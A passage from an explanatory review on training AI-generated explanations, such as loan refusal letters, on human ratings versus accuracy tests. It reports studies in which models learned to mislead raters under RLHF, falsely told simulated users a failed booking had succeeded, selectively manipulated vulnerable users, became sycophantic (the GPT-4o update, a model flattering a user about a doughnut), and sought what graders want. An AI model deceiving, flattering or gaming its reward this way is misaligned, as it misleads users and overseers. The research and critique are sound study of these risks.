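For each pair of sentences, Bailleux and colleagues assembled five explanations and ranked them in an order fixed in advance. The best came from an earlier dataset of human-written explanations. The other four came from templates and ranged from a short but sound reason to a nonsensical one about migrating penguins. A formula then gave each explanation a score within a range set for its rank, with small bonuses for features such as the use of a word like "because."

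The reward model learns from lists of five scored explanations. A model trained to predict each score separately gave the best explanation 0.51 and the nonsensical one 0.48, which left the generator almost nothing to learn from. A "listwise" model converts the true scores of all five explanations into probabilities, does the same with its own scores, and learns to make the two sets match. It gave the same two explanations 0.91 and 0.13. Training the generator took 1,000 steps with listwise rewards and 3,200 with Bradley–Terry rewards, but never converged with the separately predicted scores.

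In the exact solution, the effect of training depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β, which may partly explain the difference. If the bank's reward model shrank the gap between the two letters from 0.5 to 0.05, training at a β of 0.25 would raise the income explanation's share only from 30% to 34%. Listwise rewards may therefore do better partly because they change the generator more, and a smaller β could have the same effect. The ranking was also easy to learn, and all four of the larger models in the study reproduced it perfectly. Template sentences are probably much easier to tell from human writing than one plausible explanation is from another.

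Tiwari and Chauhan trained a small language model to explain book recommendations, using a formula to score its explanations. Length counted for 50% of the score, with full marks at 40 words. Keywords about the book and the customer's interests counted for 30%, and complete sentences and punctuation for 20%. The model had no access to the recommender's calculations, so it could only write a plausible reason for a choice already made. In a simulation, its explanations raised clicks by 22.5% compared with showing no explanation, while the same model without the extra training raised them by 15.6%. The simulation was programmed to make a click more likely when an explanation suited the customer's interests.

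This study also shows the purpose of the penalty term. When the researchers removed it, the average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but the generator often wrote formulaic text full of keywords. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a run that kept the penalty but used a lower learning rate also reached 0.70 and produced similar text. In both cases, the generator earned a higher reward for explanations that the researchers thought were worse.

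Cheng and colleagues trained a model on public records of US mortgage applications. The model first reasons about an application, then writes an explanation, and finally approves or refuses the loan. In one stage of training, it earned a reward of 1 whenever its decision matched the lender's. Because the decision comes after the explanation, this rewards explanations that lead to the lender's decision. In a later stage, the reward depended only on the text, which scored a point if its reading level was eighth grade or below and up to another point for phrases such as "thank you" and "please."

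Consumers compared the trained model's messages with those of the untrained version 536 times. Their average satisfaction was 4.45 out of 5 for the trained model and 3.69 for the untrained one. Three loan professionals also preferred the trained model's explanations in 24 of 30 comparisons. The trained model also made better decisions, so these preferences may partly reflect its decisions rather than its explanations.

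Agreement with the lender's decision is a better reward than popularity, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The public records leave out detailed credit histories. If a lender refused an applicant because of missed payments, the model could still be rewarded for predicting the refusal from her income and saying that income was the problem. That explanation might describe the model's own reasoning, but it would mislead the applicant about why the lender refused her.

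Cheng and colleagues designed the later stage to change the tone of consumer messages without changing the decisions, and they concluded that it had worked because overall accuracy barely fell, from 84% to 82.5%. But the model's decisions shifted toward approval. Its precision (the share of its approvals that matched the lender's) fell from 0.898 to 0.830, while its recall (the share of the lender's approvals that it reproduced) rose from 0.889 to 0.967. It follows from these figures that the model went from approving about 75% of applications to about 88%, and that it reproduced only about 39% of the lender's refusals, down from 69%. This is probably because the decision depends on the text, and an approval follows more naturally from a warmer message. If so, rewarding an explanation's tone can change the decision it is supposed to explain.

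### Language models in place of raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers use a language model as the rater. Tang and colleagues had one score explanations of recommendations from 1 to 3 for informativeness and for persuasiveness, which they defined as helping the user want to buy the item. They then repeated the cycle of writing explanations, scoring them and updating the generator. During training, an algorithm adjusted the weights on the two scores so that improving one did not lower the other.

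The generator had learned from customers' reviews, so its explanations read like reviews. One that the researchers considered good was "My skin feels softer and smooth as it absorbs quickly." The system also wrote sentences like this for customers with no recorded purchase of the product, so those sentences can't be reports of the customer's own experience. They also don't include how the recommender chose the product.

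Ten university students scored a sample of the explanations to test whether the language model was a fair substitute for human raters. The average correlation between two students' scores was 0.44 for informativeness and 0.40 for persuasiveness. The average correlation between a student's scores and the language model's was 0.37 for informativeness and 0.45 for persuasiveness. Training improved the explanations according to both the students' ratings and the language model's.

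By this measure, the language model was about as good a rater as another student. This result is less reassuring for training, because averaging different students' scores partly cancels out their errors, but a single language model may make the same error every time. If the language model overrates confident claims about soft skin, the generator will learn to make them. The main evaluation also used a language model's scores, so it would probably not have exposed such an error.

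Shu and colleagues tested more directly whether simulated decisions could replace people's decisions as training data. They had a language model classify 2,712 posts repeatedly with the help of hints, which produced over 21,000 simulated decisions. They then trained a generator on these decisions and compared it with the one they had trained on people's decisions. People who used hints from the generator trained on simulated decisions were right an estimated 55.2% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the generator trained on people's decisions.

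The language model was a poor stand-in for people because it was too good at the task. With the original hints, it classified 76.4% of posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people. It could probably recognize AI writing without the hints, so its decisions were weak evidence of which hints would help a person who couldn't. Similarly, a language model that knows a lot about credit scoring might understand a letter that would confuse most applicants.

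Developers can also train the substitute on human ratings. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, used people's ratings of AI outputs, such as summaries. One model explained an output's strengths and weaknesses, and a second model used the explanation to predict the human rating. The first model received a higher reward when its explanation led the second to assign a higher probability to the actual rating. This training raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of summaries from 0.46 to 0.48. However, nobody rated the explanations themselves, so an explanation could receive a high reward for helping the second model predict the rating even if a person would learn nothing from it.

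### Few ratings and divided raters

Most explanations never get a rating, and those that do rarely get many. In the beauty-product data that Tang and colleagues used, customers had interacted with only about 0.3% of possible customer-product pairs. A bank would have a similar problem, because each letter concerns one application and normally goes to one person. Some services also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI used as an extra reward in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, but most users don't click.

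With so few judgments, chance matters a lot. If 62% of all applicants prefer the income explanation and the bank asks four of them, there is a 16% chance that most of the four will choose the address explanation and a 33% chance of a tie. A reward model addresses this by pooling judgments of many different letters and learning which features people tend to prefer.

Raters may prefer explanations for features that have little to do with accuracy. Shu and colleagues studied people's choices between two lists of hints about AI-written posts, one suggesting that an AI wrote the post and the other that a human did. People chose the correct list only 50.8% of the time, but when one list was over 50 words longer than the other, they chose the longer one 58.7% of the time. A reward model trained on data like this can learn to prefer longer explanations, but can learn hardly any preference for correct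 ones.

Raters also disagree. In the comparisons that Wiegreffe and colleagues ran, agreement between crowdworkers ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers recommend combining several people's judgments and removing raters whose answers differ from the rest. This is sensible if those raters are careless, but it would also remove a rater who knew the bank's points table and therefore kept rejecting a letter that everyone else liked.

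The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a slight preference shared by all applicants from a split between applicants with opposite preferences. A 62% preference for the income explanation might mean that every applicant slightly favors it, or that 62 out of 100 applicants always prefer it and the other 38 always prefer the address explanation. The reward gap is 0.5 in both cases, and training at a β of 0.25 gives 76% of all applicants the income explanation, including most of those who prefer the address explanation.

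### Personalized rewards

One remedy is to learn what each person or group prefers. Tang and colleagues sorted users into five groups by their past purchases and reviews. For one user in each group, they wrote three examples of how to score an explanation. A language model then generated more examples for each user and product and used them to score new explanations. Replacing these tailored examples with the handwritten ones made the explanations less informative, according to the model's own scores. The tailored examples were still only the model's estimates of what users prefer, since the users had not rated any explanations.

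If the bank could learn applicants' real preferences, it could send the income explanation to the 62 people who prefer it and the address explanation to the other 38. Everyone would get the letter they like better, and 62 people would get the wrong reason, down from 76 with the shared generator. But all 62 would be inclined to accept it. The 38 applicants who might have rated the income explanation poorly would never see it, and the bank could not detect the problem from its ratings.

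## Whether training on ratings favours persuasion over accuracy

If the bank trains its generator on applicants' ratings, the ratings will probably rise. This could be because the letters have become more accurate or more convincing. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), the data scientist Bernease Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which stay close to the model, from persuasive ones, which also cater to what people prefer or find easy. Herman warned that researchers who evaluate and optimize explanations by people's reactions may build people's biases into the explanations and make the model less transparent.

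Applied to ratings, the argument goes like this:

1. Raters can't fully check whether an explanation is accurate.
2. Some features make an explanation appealing, and they raise its rating whether or not it is accurate.
3. Training on ratings increases whatever raises ratings.
4. Training therefore makes explanations more appealing, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

"Appeal" here means everything other than accuracy that raises a rating, such as fluency, length or a friendly tone. It overlaps with persuasiveness, but a refusal letter can be pleasant to read without persuading anyone to accept the decision.

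### What raters can check

An applicant can't check her refusal letter against the bank's points table, so the first premise holds in that case. But developers train language models mostly on judgments of ordinary answers, which raters can check in part.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people can judge whether a language model's output is correct. They gave 35 experienced readers a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. The readers had three minutes to choose the right answer, and earned twice as much if they did. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the readers accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong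 answers and the students accepted 30% of the wrong programs.

The raters caught more than half of the mistakes, but missed many even when they could see the evidence. Time pressure probably explains some of the misses, since the people who produced the answer key for the passages had no time limit.

Experience with AI also affects how often explanations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then switch. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, text explanations misled people without AI experience 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Most loan applicants would be closer to the inexperienced group.

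### How far appeal works without accuracy

Jargon and irrelevant neuroscience can make people more satisfied with an explanation without making it more informative. It is harder to convince people of a wrong conclusion with a false explanation.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested this with 589 people. Participants rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. GPT-3 generated an honest and a deceptive explanation for each news headline by completing the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because". Some participants saw only the verdict, without an explanation.

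| Feedback from the AI | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when a deceptive explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict, but the explanations added to it. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Danry and colleagues had not planned it in advance. Also, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point but down three, so an explanation that contradicts a correct belief can change the rating more than one that supports it.

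The researchers had filtered the explanations to get good examples of both kinds, so the results don't show how convincing a typical false explanation is. Deceptive explanations were less effective when their conclusions didn't follow from their premises, a fault the income explanation doesn't have. This difference suggests that people can use the faults they see in a text to resist deception.

Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read a language model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. An appealing feature such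 as a confident tone can therefore be informative if developers tie it to accuracy.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested an AI's influence on choices where accuracy didn't favor either option. Fifty specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI coding agent. At four points in the analysis, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists followed it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was not necessarily a mistake, but it shows how strongly an AI's case can move even experts. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

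### Persuasion and the quality of decisions

A more persuasive explanation doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

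The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but had no significant effect on how often people were right. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if explanations made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it in every case, they would gain 3.5 points of accuracy from its correct predictions and lose 1.5 from its mistakes. That net gain of 2 points would be easy to miss. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes.

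*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment. It analyzed 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators who screened entries to a competition for social innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people who worked alone. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more but did not further improve their decisions.

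Later findings from this project are less favorable to explanations. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the AI's reasons suppressed "productive overrides," in which an evaluator correctly rejects its advice. Evaluators were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, so they turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. A loan officer reviewing the bank's refusals would be in a similar position, because the AI would refuse some people who should have got a loan.

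Other experiments show less harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper still cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

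Researchers can also overstate the danger. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues first called a 2026 paper "The Persuasion Paradox." People in their experiments caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave fluent explanations, and 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of how likely it was to be right. In August they gave the paper a milder title and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they compared fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They now conclude that no single kind works best for every task.

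Together, these experiments are good evidence that inaccurate explanations can persuade people. They are weaker evidence about ratings, because most of them measured what people believed or did, and a person can accept or act on an explanation without rating it highly.

### A rating as accuracy plus appeal

Suppose that a letter's rating is the sum of two parts:

> rating = checkable accuracy + appeal

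Suppose a letter's rating is the sum of its appeal and its checkable accuracy, which is the part of its accuracy that raters can detect. Suppose also that the two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). If appeal has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 4 and checkable accuracy has a variance of 1, the variance of the rating is 5.

Accuracy accounts for one fifth of this total. If a letter's rating is one point above average, the best guess is that 0.2 points come from accuracy and 0.8 from appeal. If the bank picks the best-rated of five letters, its rating will, on average, be 2.6 points above the generator's usual rating, with the same split of about 0.5 points from accuracy and 2.1 from appeal. If the bank could pick the most accurate of the five instead, accuracy would rise by about 1.2 points.

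Reinforcement learning gives the same split. Under the exact solution for training with a penalty β, each part's average rises by its variance divided by β:

> gain in accuracy = 1 / β
>
> gain in appeal = 4 / β

Training harder, with a smaller β, produces a larger gain in both, but appeal is always 80% of the expected gain in rating.

The model supports the premise that training increases whatever raises ratings. But accuracy need not suffer, since the letters in this model become more accurate as well as more appealing. The bank would be wrong to attribute the whole increase in ratings to greater accuracy.

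The ratio of four is only an illustration. In the judgments that Wiegreffe and colleagues collected, acceptability correlated only 0.17 with factual accuracy, so accuracy by itself would account for about 3% of the variation in acceptability (0.17 squared), compared with 20% in the example. The true share will differ between tasks, and will be higher if raters have time to check the explanations or if some of them are obviously wrong.

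### When accuracy falls

Accuracy can fall if more accurate letters tend to be less appealing. The gain in accuracy then depends on both its own variance and its covariance with appeal, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

> gain in accuracy = (variance of accuracy + covariance) / β

With the same variances as before and a β of 1, the results are:

| Correlation between accuracy and appeal | Change in accuracy | Change in appeal |
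|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +5.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| −0.25 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +3.0 |
| −0.75 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

A weak negative correlation between appeal and accuracy only slows the improvement in accuracy. In this example, accuracy falls only if the correlation is below −0.5. If the variance of appeal were 16 times that of accuracy, instead of four times, accuracy would fall at any correlation below −0.25.

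Accuracy and appeal conflict when the truth is complicated or surprising, as it is in the address explanation. They also conflict when space is limited, since a sentence of sympathy in a 60-word letter may replace one about the woman's debts. The conflict may get worse as training goes on. Early in training, a generator can often improve both at once, for example by removing a garbled sentence that is also false. After the easy improvements, more of the remaining ways to raise a rating may involve giving up some accuracy.

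In other cases, the two support each other. A reader who catches one false statement may distrust the whole letter, however friendly it is. The model leaves this out because it adds the two parts together. If raters often catch errors, training on their ratings could improve accuracy much more than the model predicts.

Faithfulness is more vulnerable than checkable accuracy. If applicants can't detect whether a letter is faithful, faithfulness adds nothing to the rating, so its own variance drops out of the formula and only its covariance with the rating is left. If faithful letters are exactly as appealing as unfaithful ones, and no more accurate in ways that readers can check, training won't change how many of them the generator writes. If they are slightly less appealing, training will make them rarer. This is why the generator in the earlier example shifted from the address explanation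 to the income explanation.

### An experiment on training and its critics

Wen and colleagues tested how training a model on a reward based on human approval affects people's judgments. For the questions about passages, they trained one model on a reward fitted to people's judgments of similar answers, and another on a general reward fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People's judgments agreed with this reward almost as well as with one another.

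The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output, before and after training:

| Task | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about passages | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues' headline figures, 24.1% and 18.3%, are the percentage-point increases in the first and last rows. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

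The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The original question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tended to write. People spent at least as much time checking the trained models' outputs as the original models', so carelessness doesn't explain why they missed more errors.

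For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the problem.

In December 2025, three other researchers, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputed the evidence. Their review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found two serious problems in the question-answering task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

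A model in this position can do little except guess and defend its guess. The starting model already chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and when the critics repeated the original training, the trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it argue before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%. When they again withheld the text missing from the original experiment but kept the other changes, the model became much less accurate, but they did not see the original pattern of accuracy falling as the reward rose. The missing text clearly matters, but it may not fully explain the original result.

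The critics did not repeat the part of the experiment with people. Their result shows that training on a preference reward can make answers more accurate, but not whether the remaining mistakes became more convincing. Both could happen at once, as in the model of accuracy plus appeal. The critics also did not retrain the programming model. The code had cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this accounted for most of the effect in that task.

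Wen's group replied that such truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They accept that how "unintended" the result was is debatable, but they still think it illustrates how a model can learn to mislead people without anyone planning it.

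The criticism is serious because the paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning these choices. The experiment is weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, at least when the model and the reward model can both read the source.

For refusal letters, however, the disputed conditions are fairly realistic. A reward model that never saw the passage is like an applicant who never sees the points table. A model that saw only a fragment of the passage is like a generator with no access to the calculation it has to explain. The experiment didn't test explanations of this kind, so it can't show how large the effect would be. But the critics' main objection was that neither model had the information it needed to reward or give the right answer, and that applies equally to a bank that trains its generator on applicants' ratings.

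### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that a system trained on people's feedback has an incentive to mislead them. They think the danger is clearer with feedback from users than from paid annotators. An annotator follows instructions, usually has no stake in the answer, and may earn more for judging it correctly, as the readers in Wen's experiment did. A user can click thumbs up for any reason, and may do so because she is relieved or flattered, or because she believes the system has done something it hasn't.

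One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had already studied this with Marcus Williams and others in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the trained model told users it had made a booking when the booking had failed, because users who believed this gave it better feedback.

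Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety data or using another language model to filter the training examples helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

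The researchers simulated the users and made some of them easy to manipulate, so the experiment shows what training can do under such feedback but not how often real users give it.

Real users can have some sense that an adviser is misleading them. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one of these also used established influence techniques. The misaligned advisers made the odds of people preferring a worse option about 5 to 8 times as high.

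For the financial decisions, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two misaligned ones, so training on these ratings would favor the neutral adviser. For the emotional decisions, the figures were 87.2% for the neutral adviser and 86.5% and 75.6% for the misaligned ones. People called one misaligned adviser helpful almost as often as the neutral one, so training on these ratings would do very little to discourage its kind of advice.

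### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

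OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. Users' reactions were part of both the training and the testing, so a flaw that users liked could pass both. A bank would have the same problem if it trained its generator on applicants' ratings and then used new ratings to check whether the letters had improved.

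This is the best evidence that the problem can occur in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its account an early assessment. Sycophancy also differs from inaccuracy, and OpenAI didn't report whether the model's answers had become less accurate. The case doesn't show that developers should ignore clicks, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

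### Learning what the grader wants

The argument so far depends only on the assumption that training makes highly rated outputs more common. A capable model might also learn to work out what its grader wants and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested for this using several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one kind of behavior and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader preferred.

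A model that seeks high ratings could adapt when its grader changes. Suppose the bank replaced applicants as raters with a panel that liked short letters citing several causes. An ordinary generator would need many new ratings to learn this preference, but a reward-seeking one might change its letters as soon as it had information about the panel. The same tendency might make the letters more faithful if the panel could see the points table, so the danger comes from graders who can't check what they are grading.

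The researchers had taught the models what the graders wanted, and did not study explanations. Their result is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, but it is not evidence that models trained on ratings of explanations already have it.

### Answers and explanations of a system's own decisions

Most of the evidence about training comes from general answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong capital of France, anyone can look up the right one, and some raters will already know the answer is wrong. Complaints about mistakes can also reach the developer, which gives accuracy another way to affect the reward. In the model's terms, much of a general answer's accuracy is checkable, though checking often takes time.

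Raters have no public answer against which to check a system's explanation of its own decision. The developer can run experiments on the system, but raters usually can't. They also can't take fluent writing as a sign of knowledge, because a language model can write fluently about why a bank refused an application without access to the bank's calculation.

The closest existing test comes from Shu and colleagues, who trained a generator on people's preferences. Its hints were popular but barely helped readers. This tested whether the explanations were useful, not whether they described how a system had reached a decision. Nobody in these studies trained a generator on applicants' ratings and then compared its letters with how the system that refused the applicants worked.

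The argument is therefore strongest for explanations that raters can't check, which is also where researchers have tested it least. For general answers, training on people's judgments probably increases appeal, but it can also increase accuracy, as the corrected version of Wen's experiment suggests. There is much less reason to expect accuracy to rise with ratings when raters can't check the explanations. Whether accuracy falls depends on whether the true reason is less appealing than the alternative. For example, an applicant with a very low income and a long-standing address might get the same income explanation as the woman, and it would be right.

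## Training explanations on tests of accuracy and understanding

Unlike an applicant, the bank can check a letter against the points table. It can also invent applications, run them through the system and see what changes the decision. It could therefore reward letters for something other than ratings, such as helping people predict the system's decisions or naming a factor that does affect the score. Such tests take more work than asking people whether they like a letter, and a generator can learn to pass some of them without explaining anything better.

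### Predicting new decisions

To turn simulatability into a score, researchers often have a person predict the system's output on new cases twice. In the version described in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor P sees a question x, the system's answer y and a new question x′, and guesses the system's answer to x′. P then gets the explanation e as well and guesses again:

> first guess = P(x, y, x′)
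>
> second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy from the first guess to the second. Without the first guess, the score would also reflect what the reader already knew.

Suppose the bank shows someone the woman's refused application and ten copies of it with some details changed. A higher salary raises her income points from 21 to 24, lower debts raise her debt points from 17 to 25, and a longer stay at her address raises her address points from 8 to 30. Before reading a letter, this person assumes either a higher salary or lower debts would be enough for approval.

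| New applicants | Change from the woman's application | Score (74 passes) | Guess before reading | Guess after the income explanation | Guess after the address explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Higher salary | 49 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 2 | Higher salary, lower debts | 57 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 3 | Longer stay, lower debts | 76 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 2 | Longer stay | 68 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
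| **Correct guesses** | | | **5** | **2** | **8** |

The address explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, so it scores +30 points. The income explanation lowers accuracy to 20%, so it scores −30. A generator trained on this score would learn to write the address explanation even if most people preferred the other letter.

The result depends heavily on the choice of new cases. The system refuses seven of these ten applicants, so someone who always guessed "refuse" would get 70% right without understanding anything. Drawing the ten from the bank's files could cause a worse problem. If applicants with higher salaries had usually also stayed longer at their addresses and owed less, the income explanation would help people predict the decisions, and training would reward it. Editing salary, time at address and debt separately removes that correlation.

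Counting guesses as right or wrong also ignores how wrong each guess was. After the address explanation, the reader's two mistakes concern applicants who were only 6 points short, while after the income explanation, the reader expects approval for people who were 25 points short. In *Loss in Value* (2025), Hamid, Dodge and colleagues graded people's predictions of a game-playing AI's moves by subtracting the value the AI assigned to the predicted move from the value it assigned to its own move. Sixty-nine people each used one of two versions of the AI's explanations and made 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the versions on one prediction, while graded scoring showed a noticeable difference on six.

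One version listed the AI's five best moves, and over a third of the people who saw it commented that it was useful. The list helped on three of the six predictions. On the other three, the game had just changed course, so the list was outdated and people who relied on it did worse. A rating would have shown only that people liked the list.

### Language models as readers

Training needs thousands of scores, more than most developers can afford to collect from people. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) therefore used a language model as the reader. They gave another model questions with a planted hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The reader saw this model's written reasoning and predicted what it would answer without the hint. If the prediction was right, the reasoning became an example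 to imitate. If the prediction was wrong, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the reader could predict correctly.

This worked well for hints. On one set of questions, the reader caught 87% of cases where a hint had changed the answer, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate under 3%. Across the main tests, a measure combining missed cases and false alarms improved by about 35 points. In one example, a user suggested that it was fine to have eaten her husband's last doughnut. After training, the model reasoned that eating it was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view.

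When Hase and Potts replaced the hints with ordinary related questions, the gain in simulatability was much smaller, about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the reader's predictions improved just as much when it saw only the model's answers, so the gain there came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. Any system that both decides and explains can raise its simulatability by becoming more consistent, but the bank's points system can't, because training the letters doesn't change the scoring.

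Even for hints, the training mainly improved reasoning about those in favor of an answer, which rose from 34 to 72 on the combined measure. Reasoning about hints *against* an answer rose only from 53 to 57. A bank that trained its generator to mention religion's influence on a decision couldn't assume that the explanations would also mention the influence of gender.

A small version of this training costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours. Much of the speed comes from the rewriting step. With reinforcement learning alone, the model needed over ten hours to reach a level it reached in two hours with rewriting, and its reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words.

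In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for more varied training material. Their AI agent searches a model's responses for odd behavior, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior persists. For example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30. One investigation costs about $1 to $2. The researchers used about 22,000 investigations to train the smaller of their models to write explanations, which would have cost $22,000 to $44,000 at that rate. To save money, they ran fewer and smaller experiments for the training data.

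Models trained on these experiments became better at predicting whether an edit would change their behavior, including on kinds of prompts not covered in training. Training them to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak language models predict the behavior, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, and so misled strong ones. A bank that used a weak model as its reader could therefore reward letters that would mislead a well-informed loan officer. Using several readers of different ability would expose the problem.

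Karvonen and colleagues also found that a model learned to predict its own behavior no better than a second model learned to predict it from the same data. If this holds more widely, the bank loses little by having a separate model write its letters. But they tested only two small models, and other researchers have found that models do predict themselves better than other models can in a narrower setting.

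### Performance without the explanation, and response time

The pension study in *Beyond Satisfaction* tested people on new cases after taking the explanations away. A bank could test loan officers the same way and reward explanations that led to better decisions a week later. This defeats the trick that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, in which highlighted punctuation marks warn users that an answer is wrong, because the highlights only help while they are on the screen.

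However, each score requires a whole session of practice and testing. The session usually includes many explanations, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. An explanation can also score well by teaching a shortcut. For example, if officers learned to approve anyone who had lived in one place for ten years, they might match most of the system's decisions without knowing that it counts debts.

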